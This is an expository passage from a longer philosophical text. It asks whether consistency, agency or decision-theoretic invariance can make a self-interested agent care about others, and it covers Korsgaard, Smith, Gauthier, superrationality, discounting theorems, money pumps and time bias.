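A critic might say that "I am an agent" gives Ann and Ben different reasons, since each necessarily values only their own purposes. Beyleveld answers that Ann can't think of herself as the particular agent she is without also thinking of herself as a member of the class of agents.

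Ann can accept this and still resist the conclusion. If being an agent requires her to defend her own freedom, it also requires Ben to defend his. But it doesn't follow that she must respect Ben's freedom, just as it doesn't follow from "all parents ought to feed their own children" that each parent ought to feed everyone's. Even after Ann universalizes the requirement, it requires only that each agent defend their own freedom. Beyleveld's version seems to face Williams's objection again here.

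Even if Gewirth's argument succeeded, it would leave agents with a wide choice of final goals. Beyleveld describes the principle as letting people live by almost any values as long as they don't damage other agents' freedom and well-being against those agents' will. The burglar would have to stop stealing, but he could still want other people's silver.

### Are reasons public?

Christine Korsgaard agrees that consistency alone can't get from Ann's reasons to Ben's. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she blames the assumption that reasons are a kind of private property.

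Korsgaard's argument begins with self-consciousness. In her view, other animals act on their desires, while people can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. To answer, they need a principle, and which principle they adopt depends on how they think of themselves. If the principle covers only the desire of the moment, they act on each desire as it comes. If it covers their whole life, they are some sort of egoist. It is the moral law only if it covers every rational being. These possibilities correspond roughly to Ann caring about herself today, about herself on both days, and about everyone. Korsgaard admits that the need for a principle doesn't settle which one Ann should choose.

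Korsgaard then argues that people need some conception of who they are because they are human, by which she means reflective animals that can't act without reasons. She concludes that anyone who acts must value her own humanity, but this doesn't show that Ann must value Ben's. Consistency forces Ann to admit that Ben's humanity gives him reasons in the same way that hers gives her reasons, but it doesn't force her to share his. Korsgaard adds that, even if the argument from consistency worked, it would show only that Ann owes it to herself to treat Ben well, not that she owes it to Ben.

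To fill the gap, Korsgaard uses Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument against private languages. Suppose I use "S" for a sensation that nobody else could identify, and that I can identify only as the one that makes me feel like saying "S". Then I can never use the word wrongly, so it has no meaning. According to Korsgaard, meaning requires someone who lays down how to use a word and someone who could disobey. She thinks the same is true of reasons, because calling something a reason for an act means that one *should* do the act because of it, and it must be possible to fail to do so. When I act on reasons, I play both parts myself. But she argues that if I can bind myself, I can bind other people in the same way.

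Korsgaard finds support for this in ordinary life. If someone calls your name in the street, you stop, or you feel you owe them an excuse. People seem to need a reason *not* to take others into account. But an egoist can reply that this is just psychology, and that humans give in easily to pressure.

Korsgaard answers with an argument she credits to Thomas Nagel, in which a stranger is tormenting you and you ask him how he would like it if someone did that to him. He realises that he would resent it as well as dislike it, because he would think his tormentor had an obligation to stop. That obligation would come simply from his being a person. You are a person too, so he has an obligation to stop tormenting you. Korsgaard thinks he could avoid this conclusion only by hearing your words as noise, which nobody can do with a language they know.

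Korsgaard's analogy with language supports less than she needs. As she acknowledges, Wittgenstein's argument rules out only a language that nobody else could learn, not every personal language. By analogy, it would rule out only reasons that nobody else could understand. But when one loaf is left, Ben understands Ann's reason for taking it and still wants the loaf for himself.

Beyleveld considers Korsgaard's appeal to Wittgenstein misdirected and unnecessary. If the tormentor thinks that others have an obligation not to torment him simply because he is human, then logic alone commits him to the same obligation towards every other human. Korsgaard needs Wittgenstein only to stop the tormentor from doubting that his victim is a person. Beyleveld sees this as a problem about applying the moral law, not about establishing it.

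So the argument depends on whether the tormentor has to think that others would wrong him by tormenting him. He might hate it and fight back without thinking that it wrongs him. Korsgaard believes her appeal never really fails to move people. She may be right about human beings, but the egoist has already granted that humans respond to one another's demands.

### Desires that every ideal agent would share

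Michael Smith uses the nature of agency to argue for a limited version of the convergence thesis. He claims that an agent who lacks certain desires is a worse agent as a result.

Smith used to defend a stronger version. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that all ideal reasoners would end up with the same basic desires, because they would all arrive at the same beliefs about what is worth desiring. *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith 2024) explains why this argument failed, using two imaginary philosophers called Shinger and Shcanlon. Each adjusts their principles and judgments about cases until everything fits together, and each considers the other's premises and finds grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who judges acts by principles that people could not reasonably reject. We can't dismiss either of them for starting from bad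 premises unless we already know what is worth desiring, which we were supposed to learn from the agreement of ideal reasoners.

Smith's newer argument starts from the idea that some kinds of thing have a built-in standard of success. A parasite lives off its host, so a good parasite does this well. An agent learns about the world and satisfies its desires, so a good agent does both well. An ideal agent also does them robustly, meaning it would still succeed if its desires or circumstances were different. In a 2018 lecture, *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?*, Smith derives several desires from this standard.

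Suppose an agent wants to believe that grass is red. It can't satisfy this desire and also know that grass is green. To guard against such conflicts, an ideal agent needs a stronger desire not to interfere with its ability to know the world. Its present desires could also damage its future abilities, so it must want to help its later self and not interfere with it.

Smith then points to a "striking" symmetry between an agent's later self and other agents. Ann tomorrow is vulnerable to what Ann does today, much as each person is vulnerable to what others do. Ann's success is most secure if the people around her want to help her and not interfere with her, and have enough self-control to behave well when they don't feel like it. Smith concludes that ideal agents want to help all agents and not to interfere with any of them, and that they live among other ideal agents.

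Smith's ideal agent wants to avoid interfering herself, rather than to minimise the total amount of interference, so she is closer to Pettit's Quaker than to Russell.

In the 2024 paper, Smith compares this view with a Humean theory, on which reason requires only that an agent's basic desires be coherent and suitably general. Humean ideal agents can get what they want if other people's desires happen to fit with theirs, if they can dominate everyone else, or if nobody can reach them. But their success is fragile, because any of these conditions could easily have failed. Smith thinks his own theory makes ideal agents more secure without adding anything mysterious to the world. He doesn't claim to have shown that it is better than every other theory.

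Smith now thinks that ideal agents would share only the desires to help and not to interfere. Their other desires could differ greatly, and he no longer regards this as a problem. He admits that the argument is very vague about how much weight the shared desires should have, and suggests that people could settle this partly by agreeing on social rules.

The symmetry may not support as much as Smith needs. Ann makes herself more secure by taking care of her later self, but taking care of Ben makes him more secure instead. To be safe herself, she needs *Ben* to care about *her*, which gives her a reason to want kind neighbours, and perhaps to encourage kindness in them, but not yet a reason to be kind. Smith avoids the problem by making ideal company part of what it takes to be an ideal agent. But a parasite can be excellent without wishing other parasites well, and it isn't obvious why agents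 should be different.

### Cooperating with someone who reasons as you do

Ann may still have selfish reasons to treat Ben well, and a game called the prisoner's dilemma helps show when. *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Hofstadter, 1983) traces the game to Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood, who discovered it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. In the game, Ann and Ben each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do, and each cares only about their own points.

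| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3 each | Ann 0, Ben 5 |
| Ann defects | Ann 5, Ben 0 | 1 each |

If Ben cooperates, Ann gets 5 points by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So she does better by defecting whatever Ben does, and the same is true for him. But if they both defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

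Douglas Hofstadter argued that "superrational" players would cooperate, an idea he took further in *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery* (1983). Suppose Ann and Ben reason identically and both know it. Then they will make the same choice, so neither will get 5 or 0. Ann only has to compare the 3 she gets if both cooperate with the 1 she gets if both defect, so she cooperates.

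In a passage quoted in the online essay *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, Hofstadter describes the idea as a belief that reasoning is universal among rational thinkers, so if it leads him to cooperate, it will lead the others to cooperate too. He didn't think that Ann's choice causes Ben's.

But two identical reasoners would also make the same choice if they both defected. To conclude that she should cooperate, Ann must compare what happens if they both cooperate with what happens if they both defect. A critic will say that she should treat Ben's choice as fixed, since she can't affect it, and that she then does better by defecting.

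Even if Ann accepts Hofstadter's way of deciding, it works only when the players are very similar. Suppose she thinks there is a probability p that Ben will make the same choice as she does, whatever she chooses. Then:

- if she cooperates, she expects 3p points;
- if she defects, she expects p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p points.

Cooperating is better for Ann only if p, the probability that Ben matches her choice, is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. The argument can also fail if one agent is more powerful than the other. If Ann is so strong that she would get 4 points when both defect, which is more than the 3 she gets when both cooperate, she defects even if Ben is certain to match her.

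When superrationality leads to cooperation, it changes what the players do but not what they want. Ann cooperates to get more points for herself. If the points measured how much misery each player could inflict on some third person, two identical reasoners would still cooperate, and the third person would suffer more than if both had defected.

### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

David Gauthier tried to justify cooperation between self-interested people who aren't copies of each other. Darwall (1986) describes Gauthier's argument in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever best satisfies his own preferences. A constrained maximizer usually does the same, but in a prisoner's dilemma he makes mutually beneficial agreements when he can and keeps them, even though he could gain more by breaking them.

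Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can tell to some extent what kind of person they are dealing with. People won't make agreements with someone they recognise as a straightforward maximizer, so straightforward maximizers miss out on the benefits of cooperation. It is therefore rational to be a constrained maximizer. Gauthier added that if a fully rational person's dispositions to choose are rational, then so are the choices that follow from them. So it is rational for people to keep an agreement even when they would gain more by cheating.

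Whether Ann benefits from being constrained depends on how translucent she is. Suppose Ben cooperates only with people he believes are constrained, and he judges them correctly with probability t. If Ann is constrained and cooperates, she expects 3t points. If she is a straightforward maximizer and defects, she expects t + 5(1 − t). As before, she does better by being constrained only if Ben is right more than about 71% of the time. Darwall notes that a person who is good at hiding their motives may do better by only seeming to be constrained.

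Derek Parfit denied that a rational disposition always leads to rational acts. In an example he took from the economist Thomas Schelling, someone is about to threaten you, and you can take a drug that makes you behave randomly for a short time. Threats don't work on people who can't respond to them, so it is rational to take the drug, but what you do under its influence is still irrational. Gauthier can reply that drugged behaviour doesn't follow any principle, while a constrained maximizer acts on one. Parfit also pointed out that it can be rational to become someone who carries out threats, because then people are more likely to give in. He argued that it may still be irrational to carry out a threat that has failed, which Gauthier denied.

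Parfit had another objection, which he credited to Shelly Kagan. One argument for constrained maximization is that a straightforward maximizer would choose to adopt it. But if straightforward maximization is the correct theory of rational action, constrained maximization is wrong, because the two theories conflict. And if straightforward maximization is not correct, it doesn't matter what a straightforward maximizer would choose.

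Darwall thinks Gauthier can avoid this objection by assessing the rationality of dispositions first and counting an act as rational if it comes from a rational disposition. But Gauthier still judges dispositions by how well they satisfy the agent's preferences. Darwall asks why we shouldn't judge acts the same way, which would make it rational to break an agreement whenever doing so satisfies the agent's preferences better than keeping it.

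Darwall also doubts that Ann needs a new theory of rational action to gain other people's trust. She could instead have a strong preference for keeping her agreements. If people could see that she had it, they would be willing to cooperate with her, and she would satisfy her own preferences by keeping her word. Acquiring this preference would change what she wants, as in Bostrom's case of an agent that adopts a goal of honouring its commitments. But she would acquire it to serve the goals she already had, and it would benefit only people she had made agreements with. Gauthier's own proposal doesn't require even this change, so a constrained maximizer can be as selfish as before.

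Smith rejects Gauthier's theory because it implies that people have moral obligations only if others can read their motives, which would exempt many ordinary adults. He objects similarly to Gilbert Harman's view that moral obligations depend on shared intentions to cooperate, since this exempts powerful, selfish people who don't need anyone's cooperation. These are good objections to both views as accounts of morality, but self-interest does have these limits. If Ann can take every loaf, and Ben can neither stop her nor offer her anything in return, self-interest gives her no reason to leave him one.

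## What invariance proves about consistent preferences

The arguments from moral language and from agency were meant to lead Ann from things she already accepts to some concern for Ben, but both relied on disputed premises. Decision theorists have a narrower aim. They assume that a single change, such as delaying every option by a week or adding $100 to every outcome, never alters an agent's ranking, and then prove what form the agent's preferences must take.

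### The same options in different words

The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that a rational choice can't change when only the description of the options changes. In *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics* (1981), he borrowed the logicians' word "extensionality" for this requirement and called it "so elementary that we hardly notice it". If a shopper's income and all prices double on the same day, she can afford exactly the same baskets of goods as before, so economists assume that she'll buy the same one.

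People often violate invariance. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72% chose to save 200 for certain. Another 155 people read the same story, with the same two programmes described by the number of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the gamble.

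The way a choice is described affects experts' preferences too. Arrow reports a study in which 84% of physicians preferred surgery to radiation for certain cancers when they read the chances of surviving, but only 50% did when they read the chances of dying.

The wording of the disease problem may exaggerate the framing effect, since "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400. DeKay and Dou (2024) found in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions in Gains* that mismatched descriptions like this account for part of the effect. But in a 2026 replication with 1,697 people, DeKay found that the effect persists when the descriptions are matched and complete.

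Framing can also lead people to choose something plainly worse. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions to consider together. In one, 84% took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of $1,000. In the other, 87% took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Overall, 73% made both of these choices, which add up to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, adds up to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When 86 other people saw the totals, all of them chose the better pair.

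Most theorists consider these responses mistakes. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman rank the principles behind the standard theory of choice under risk by how compelling they are, and say that everyone accepts invariance.

Bermúdez (2022), in *Against extensionality*, doesn't accept that rational preferences must stay the same however an option is described. His example is Agamemnon, who can get his becalmed fleet to Troy only by sacrificing his daughter to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships and people, and he would rather fail them than murder his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez thinks it can be rational to hold both preferences in such a complex situation.

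Lau replies in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle* that we can count the framing as part of what Agamemnon chooses. He then ranks two different things differently, which doesn't violate extensionality. But people in the disease experiment could use the same excuse. It seems better to ask whether the person would, on reflection, regard the two descriptions as the same problem. Bermúdez notes that people in the usual experiments stop ranking the options differently when someone points out that they are equivalent. Agamemnon already knows that his options are equivalent and is still torn, but he has to decide whether to kill his daughter, and his preferences don't determine the answer.

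### Delays, dates and changes of mind

A delay changes more than the description of an option, since $100 next week is not the same thing as $100 today. So Ann needs a reason to ignore it, and there are several ways in which she might do so. Suppose someone asks her these questions:

| Question | When Ann answers | Smaller payment | Larger payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | Day 0 | $100 on day 0 | $110 on day 1 |
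| Q2 | Day 0 | $100 on day 10 | $110 on day 11 |
| Q3 | Day 10 | $100 on day 10 | $110 on day 11 |

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguishes three properties that her preferences might have:

- They are **stationary** if, on any given day, adding the same delay to both payments never changes her ranking. She then answers Q1 and Q2 alike.
- They are **time invariant** if it matters only how far away the payments are when she answers, and not what the date is. She then answers Q1 and Q3 alike.
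- They are **time consistent** if her ranking of two dated payments doesn't change as time passes. She then answers Q2 and Q3 alike.

Any two of these properties imply the third. If Ann's answer to Q1 matches her answers to both Q2 and Q3, then her answers to Q2 and Q3 match each other. The same reasoning works for the other two pairs of properties. Halevy's proof applies this argument to all payments, delays and dates.

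Halevy also put questions like these to economics students in Vancouver, who chose between receiving $10 or $100 and receiving a slightly different sum a week later. They answered about both immediate and distant payments, then answered again four or five weeks later. At least half were time consistent, but only three-quarters of those had stationary preferences. About half of the time-inconsistent students also had stationary preferences, so by the theorem they must have violated time invariance. Their attitudes had changed between sessions, perhaps because some unexpectedly needed cash.

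### Why the discount rate has to be constant

To discount a benefit is to give it less weight because it comes later. Suppose Ann values a payment of x after a delay of t days at D(t)·u(x). Here u(x) is what x would be worth to her immediately, and D(t) is the weight she gives to something t days away, with D(0) = 1. Suppose also that she is indifferent between x now and y after s days:

u(x) = D(s)·u(y)

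If her preferences are stationary, she must still be indifferent when both payments come t days later:

D(t)·u(x) = D(s + t)·u(y)

We can replace u(x) with D(s)·u(y) and divide both sides by u(y), which leaves

D(s + t) = D(s)·D(t)

So D(2) is D(1) squared, D(3) is D(1) cubed, and so on. If we write δ for D(1), then D(t) = δᵗ. As long as D has no jumps, this holds for fractions of a day as well. Each further day of delay reduces the value by the same proportion, which economists call exponential discounting.

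Paul Samuelson adopted this formula in 1937 for simplicity, not as advice. Callender explains in *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* that it became a standard of rationality after Robert Strotz concluded in 1955 that only exponential discounters are sure to stick to a plan they keep reconsidering. Tjalling Koopmans and others then derived the formula from axioms, including stationarity.

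To see how a plan can fall apart, suppose that Ann instead uses a hyperbolic discount function, D(t) = 1/(1 + t), and that a dollar is always worth one unit of utility to her. On day 0, she considers Q2:

- $110 on day 11 is worth 110/12 ≈ 9.17;
- $100 on day 10 is worth 100/11 ≈ 9.09.

She plans to wait for the $110. But on day 10 she compares the payments again:

- $110 the next day is worth 110/2 = 55;
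- $100 immediately is worth 100.

So she takes the $100. An exponential discounter never switches like this, because each extra day of delay multiplies the value by the same factor, δ. If δ is 0.95, $110 a day later is equivalent to $104.50, so she always waits. If δ is 0.9, it is equivalent to $99, so she always takes the $100.

Ann changes her mind because she measures t from the current day. If she always measured it from day 0, the weights of days 10 and 11 would stay at 1/11 and 1/12, and she would stick to her plan. She would then be time consistent but not stationary, like the version of Ann who cares only about the first day, whatever the current day is. So time consistency requires exponential discounting only if she is also time invariant.

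An exponential discounter may still have regrets. If δ is 0.5, Ann will accept 6 points today in exchange for losing 10 tomorrow, because the loss counts as only 5. Tomorrow, when she has already enjoyed the 6 points, she may wish she had refused. Her preferences are still time-consistent, because time consistency concerns only choices that are still open.

### Any rate will do

Stationarity determines the shape of the discount function but not the rate. *A simple framework for the axiomatization of exponential and quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Anchugina, 2015) derives from it that each period's weight is δ times the previous one, for some positive δ. Proving that δ is less than 1 requires another axiom, impatience, which says that people prefer to have the better of two outcomes first. Without that axiom, δ could be 1, which means no discounting, or 1.1, which means later benefits count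 for more. Whether the rate ought to be zero is a separate question.

If Ann lives for only two days, stationarity allows any positive weights on those days. If she lives for three, the weights 1, 0.5 and 0.25 are stationary, while 1, 0.5 and 0.4 are not. But 1, 0.01 and 0.0001 are also stationary, though they make her almost indifferent to tomorrow.

The choice of discount rate can matter a great deal. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (Dong-Xuan and Bich, 2024) cites a survey in which economists gave the rates they would use for long-term projects. The average was 3.96%, with a standard deviation of 2.94%. At 1% a year, $100 a century from now is worth about $37 today. At 4% it is worth about $2, and at 7% about 12 cents. Such rates can reflect growing wealth as well as impatience, but all of them are compatible with stationarity.

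### Does anyone have to be stationary?

Suppose Ann chooses $100 in Q1 and $110 in Q2. Her preferences aren't stationary, but she hasn't changed her mind, since she gave both answers on the same day. As Callender points out, nobody can exploit her if she still prefers the $110 when day 10 arrives. So stationarity needs its own defence, and it isn't very appealing by itself. Callender imagines someone who prefers a three-day menu of fish, vegetables, fish to one of vegetables, fish, vegetables. Stationarity in Koopmans's sense, which the fruit eater violated, requires them to keep this preference if both menus start with an extra day of fish. But the first menu would then have fish two days in a row, and it isn't irrational to dislike that.

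Schwarz gives a similar example in *Time consistency and stationarity*. You enjoy wine occasionally. You had none yesterday and won't have any tomorrow, so you would like some today. You know that you'll have some in nine days, so you don't want any in ten. This violates stationarity, but you still won't want any when the tenth day comes, so your preferences are time consistent. They violate time invariance, because today you want wine the same day, but on the tenth day you won't. Schwarz concludes that time invariance is a stronger assumption than it looks, because it leaves out what happens on the days before and after. If we redefine it to compare whole histories, including the past, time invariance and time consistency together no longer imply stationarity.

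Callender offers a defence of stationary preferences based on two kinds of time neutrality. One is the view that it shouldn't matter where the present falls on the timeline, which he equates with time consistency. The other is the view that calendar dates shouldn't matter, which he equates with time invariance. Anyone who accepts both must have stationary preferences.

Callender acknowledges problems with both. People can rationally change their tastes, as he did when he came to prefer coffee ice cream to chocolate. Dates also matter. Strotz gave the example of wanting champagne on his birthday but not afterwards. Callender likes Steele's suggestion that we treat birthday champagne as a different good from ordinary champagne. This saves time invariance, but if we can redescribe a good whenever its date matters, time invariance no longer rules much out.

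### When Ann and Ben plan together

A group can fail to be stationary even if all its members are. Suppose Ann has a δ of 0.9 and Ben has a δ of 0.5, and they decide jointly by averaging their valuations. Together, they give a benefit one day away a weight of (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7, and one two days away (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53. If they were stationary, the weight for two days would be 0.7² = 0.49. If they take a simple average again every morning, they will sometimes abandon their plans, as the hyperbolic Ann did.

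*On the time consistency of collective preferences* (Alcalá, 2018) shows that a group can avoid this if its members' weights change over time. Each day, we multiply each person's weight by their δ and rescale the weights to add up to 1. After one day, Ann's weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.64 and Ben's falls to about 0.36. The pair now give one more day of delay a weight of about 0.76, which is what their original plan implied (0.53/0.7). They can keep to their plan, but only by giving more and more weight to Ann, the more patient of the two. If they keep their weights equal every day, they will sometimes change their plans.

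### Adding and multiplying money

Similar theorems apply to risk. An agent who maximises expected utility gives each possible outcome a number, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and chooses the option with the highest total. Suppose that adding the same sum, a, to every outcome never changes how Ann ranks gambles. Then the functions u(x) and u(x + a) must rank all gambles alike. Two utility functions do this only if we can turn one into the other by multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant. So

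u(x + a) = c(a)·u(x) + d(a)

where c(a) and d(a) don't depend on x. Let g be the slope of u. When we take slopes on both sides, the constant d(a) disappears:

g(x + a) = c(a)·g(x)

If we choose units so that g(0) = 1, then putting x = 0 shows that c(a) = g(a), and therefore

g(x + a) = g(a)·g(x)

This is the same equation we found for discounting, so g(x) = eᵏˣ for some number k. If k is 0, the slope is constant and utility is linear. Otherwise, utility is exponential. Ann is cautious if k is negative and likes risk if k is positive, and the theorem doesn't determine which.

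Now suppose that *multiplying* every outcome by the same positive number never changes her ranking. For positive sums of money, the same steps lead to g(bx) = g(b)·g(x), so the slope is a power of x. Utility is then logarithmic if the slope is 1/x, and a power of x otherwise.

With logarithmic utility, for example, Ann is indifferent between $100 for sure and an even chance of $50 or $200, because 50 × 200 = 100 × 100. If we double all the sums, she is still indifferent. But if we add $100 to all of them, she prefers the gamble, because 150 × 300 is more than 200 × 200. Among agents who maximise expected utility, only those with linear utility always keep the same preferences under both kinds of change, so they must ignore risk and consider only the average payoff.

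It isn't obvious why Ann should accept either requirement. *Psychophysical Laws in Risk Theory* (Sinn, 1985) derives the one about multiplying from Weber's law, which says roughly that the smallest change people notice in a stimulus is proportional to the size of the stimulus. But Weber's law describes human perception, so it wouldn't give a reasoner with different perceptions any reason to accept the requirement.

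There is a better case for the requirement about adding. Ann rarely knows all the other risks she faces, so it would be convenient if independent risks in the background never affected her choices. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, study preferences with this property without assuming expected utility. They prove that such an agent values a gamble X at a weighted average of the amounts

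K(X) = (1/k)·log E[eᵏˣ]

for different values of k, where E means the average over the possible outcomes. Each amount is the sure payment that an agent with exponential utility would consider as good as the gamble.

This result also helps explain the mistake with the pairs of gambles. Mu and colleagues imagine a firm whose employees make separate decisions about independent risks. Unless all the employees value gambles by the same rule of this kind, their combined decisions may be plainly worse than another available combination. The people in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment acted like a firm with a cautious employee handling gains and a reckless one handling losses.

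### A general test for invariance

Expected utility theory depends on an invariance, which theorists call independence. If we mix each of two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportions, our ranking shouldn't change. Tversky and Kahneman found that it often does. In one group, 78% preferred a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45. When both probabilities were cut to a quarter, 58% of another group preferred a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30.

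A further group heard about a game with a 75% chance of ending immediately with no prize. If it continued, they would get either $30 for sure or an 80% chance of $45, and they had to choose in advance. The overall chances of winning were again 25% and 20%, and only the description had changed, but 74% chose the $30. One could defend the earlier pattern by saying that certainty has a special value, but that can't justify this result, because the $30 was no longer certain.

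Caradonna and Chambers define invariance in a way that includes independence, stationarity and the requirements about adding and multiplying as special cases. They also give a general test for whether any complete, transitive ranking that is invariant under a given set of transformations fits a list of someone's choices. Looking for circles in the list isn't enough, as the fruit eater example showed, because every comparison has what they call "knock-on effects" on the transformed versions of the same options.

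Caradonna and Chambers treat the question as a problem in logic. They define an operation that combines restrictions on a person's ranking to produce new ones, and prove that a suitable ranking exists exactly when this process never produces a cycle. Their proof uses a result from automated theorem proving.

The method also shows what else a person must prefer, even between options they have never faced, just as stationarity and the choices with apples and bananas settled how x compares with y alone. But someone still has to choose the transformations, and the method gives no reason to accept one set over another.

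### Money pumps

One argument for consistency is that inconsistent people are easy to exploit. Suppose Ann prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. A trader can charge her a penny each time to swap her tea for cocoa, the cocoa for coffee, and the coffee for tea. She ends up with the tea she started with and three pennies less. Tversky and Kahneman mention this "money pump" as a common argument that preferences should be transitive.

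The hyperbolic Ann has a similar problem. Suppose she is due to receive $100 on day 10. On day 0, she will pay a few cents to exchange it for $110 on day 11. On day 10, she values the $110 at only $55, so she will pay $40 to switch back to the $100 immediately. She is left with less than $60, when she could have had $100 by doing nothing.

But this works only if Ann doesn't foresee that she will switch back on day 10. If she does, she has no reason to pay for the exchange on day 0. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (Ekeland and Lazrak, 2008) models agents who foresee such changes as a series of decision-makers playing a game, each of whom takes into account what the later ones will do. Even with foresight, in the paper's model of a government saving for future generations, many different policies can be stable, and successive governments may be unable to coordinate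 on one. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) gives conditions under which a person with changing tastes makes the same plan with or without foresight, and never revises it.

Exploitation also requires an actual trader. Callender compares someone who always discounts by 5% with someone who discounts by 5% except at one step, where the rate is 4.99%. In theory, a trader could exploit the second person, but only one who knows about this tiny deviation and is waiting to profit from it. If she has good reason to think no such trader exists, it's hard to see why her preferences are irrational.

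Exploitation arguments give no support to some of the invariances. The wine drinker's preferences aren't stationary, but the drinker never wants to undo an earlier choice. If Ann has logarithmic utility, her separate choices might add up to a bad combination, but she can avoid this by considering all her gambles together, without changing her attitude to risk. By contrast, if Ann already agrees that the options are the same, she hardly needs a money pump to persuade her to ignore differences of wording.

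Even where these arguments succeed, they depend on what Ann already wants. A money pump is bad for her only because she would rather have the money. Suppose she wants only for Ben to be miserable, and measures his misery in hours. She can ignore differences of wording, discount his future misery at a constant rate, and have exponential utility for the number of hours. She can meet every invariance condition in these theorems this way, because none of them requires her to trade places with Ben. Avoiding money pumps would also help her pursue this goal, since she would have more money to spend on it.

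## Whether a rational agent may care more about some times than others

The theorems about discounting don't settle whether Ann has any reason to discount next year's pleasures. People favour some times over others in three main ways, and an argument against one may not work against the others.

A person with a near bias wants good things to come soon and bad things to come late, even if that means less good or more bad overall. Parfit (1984) called this the bias towards the near and found an example in Hume, who always resolved to choose the greater good when both options were a year away, but felt a new inclination towards the nearer one as the time approached. A person with a future bias wants pains to be over and pleasures to be still to come. Pure time preference between generations means giving less weight to people's well-being just because they live later, not because they might never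 exist or might be richer. A person who favours her own present bears the loss herself, but when a generation favours its own time, the loss falls on other people.

### Is "sooner" a reason?

Jeremy Bentham counted nearness among the things that make a pleasure more valuable. Sidgwick disagreed. According to *Late Utilitarian Moral Theory and Its Development*, he thought it reasonable to disregard nearness except where it makes a pleasure more certain. John Rawls, a leading critic of utilitarianism, took the same view. The argument behind it is short:

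1. A rational preference for one outcome over another needs a difference between them that justifies it.
2. The mere fact that one comes sooner justifies nothing.
3. So a rational person doesn't prefer an outcome merely because it comes sooner.

Taken literally, the opening premise is too strong. A shopper facing two identical tins of soup has to take one, and nobody thinks she is irrational for taking the left one. But she wouldn't pay extra for it, whereas a near-biased person gives up a larger pleasure for a smaller one that comes sooner. The argument therefore needs the premise only for preferences that lead someone to give up something of value.

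Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, imagines an experimenter who offers you one cookie now or two tomorrow. You take the one now, mainly because you get it sooner. She then offers you one cookie in seven days or two in eight, and you choose the two. Time neutralists think taking the one cookie now was a mistake. Most economists object only to the pair of choices, because in a week you will presumably want to switch to the one cookie. Permissivists see no mistake, because you get less pleasure but get it sooner, and your preferences at any one time don't conflict, although you'll change your mind later.

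Callender, a permissivist, attacks the argument from arbitrariness in the 2021 paper that Greene answers. He denies that anyone has the preferences the argument is meant to rule out. As people age, their tastes and abilities change and death comes closer, and the physical processes behind ageing are hard to separate from time itself. So, he argues, real people never want something sooner *only* because it is sooner. To find a pure time preference, we would have to imagine someone who doesn't age and doesn't know that life is finite, and it is unclear why a rule for such a being should apply to us.

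Greene replies that a bad reason remains bad when it accompanies a good one. Suppose a man prefers a certain fish and chip shop because it is cheap and because it is more likely to give him food poisoning. The low price is a good reason, but it doesn't make the risk of food poisoning one, even if nobody has ever chosen a shop for that risk alone. The same goes for preferring something because it is nearer in time, even if it is also more certain. Suppose someone can have one cookie now or two tomorrow, with a one-in-five chance that tomorrow's cookies won't arrive. Waiting still brings 1.6 cookies on average, so someone who cares only about the average number of cookies and takes one now must be relying on something besides the risk.

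This answers Callender's objection to the principle. But Greene accepts that no experiment has yet isolated nearness from everything that comes with it, so even if we know that nearness is a bad reason, in practice we may be unable to tell who acts on it.

Greene also thinks that time neutrality doesn't support exponential discounting, although Callender (2023) derives it from neutralist premises in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*. If timing alone is no reason to care more about one time than another, the right discount rate is zero, and a constant rate of 5% is as arbitrary as a changing one.

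Greene thinks the dispute depends on whether we can ever criticise what people want, rather than just how their wants fit together. If we can't, permissivism is right, but if we can, near bias is an obvious candidate for criticism, because a near-biased person prefers a life that is worse by their own standards. A permissivist can dispute this last claim, since you may agree that two cookies contain more pleasure than one without agreeing that your present reasons must follow the total pleasure in your whole life.

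### A pain that may already be over

Parfit imagined waking up in hospital with no memory of the last few hours. The surgery is safe but very painful, and patients take a drug afterwards that makes them forget it. A nurse tells him that he either had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today. While she checks, he hopes he had the ten-hour one. *Future-Bias and Practical Reason* (Dougherty 2015) uses a milder version, with four hours yesterday or one hour tomorrow, so a patient who hopes for yesterday's operation is hoping for a life with three more hours of pain.

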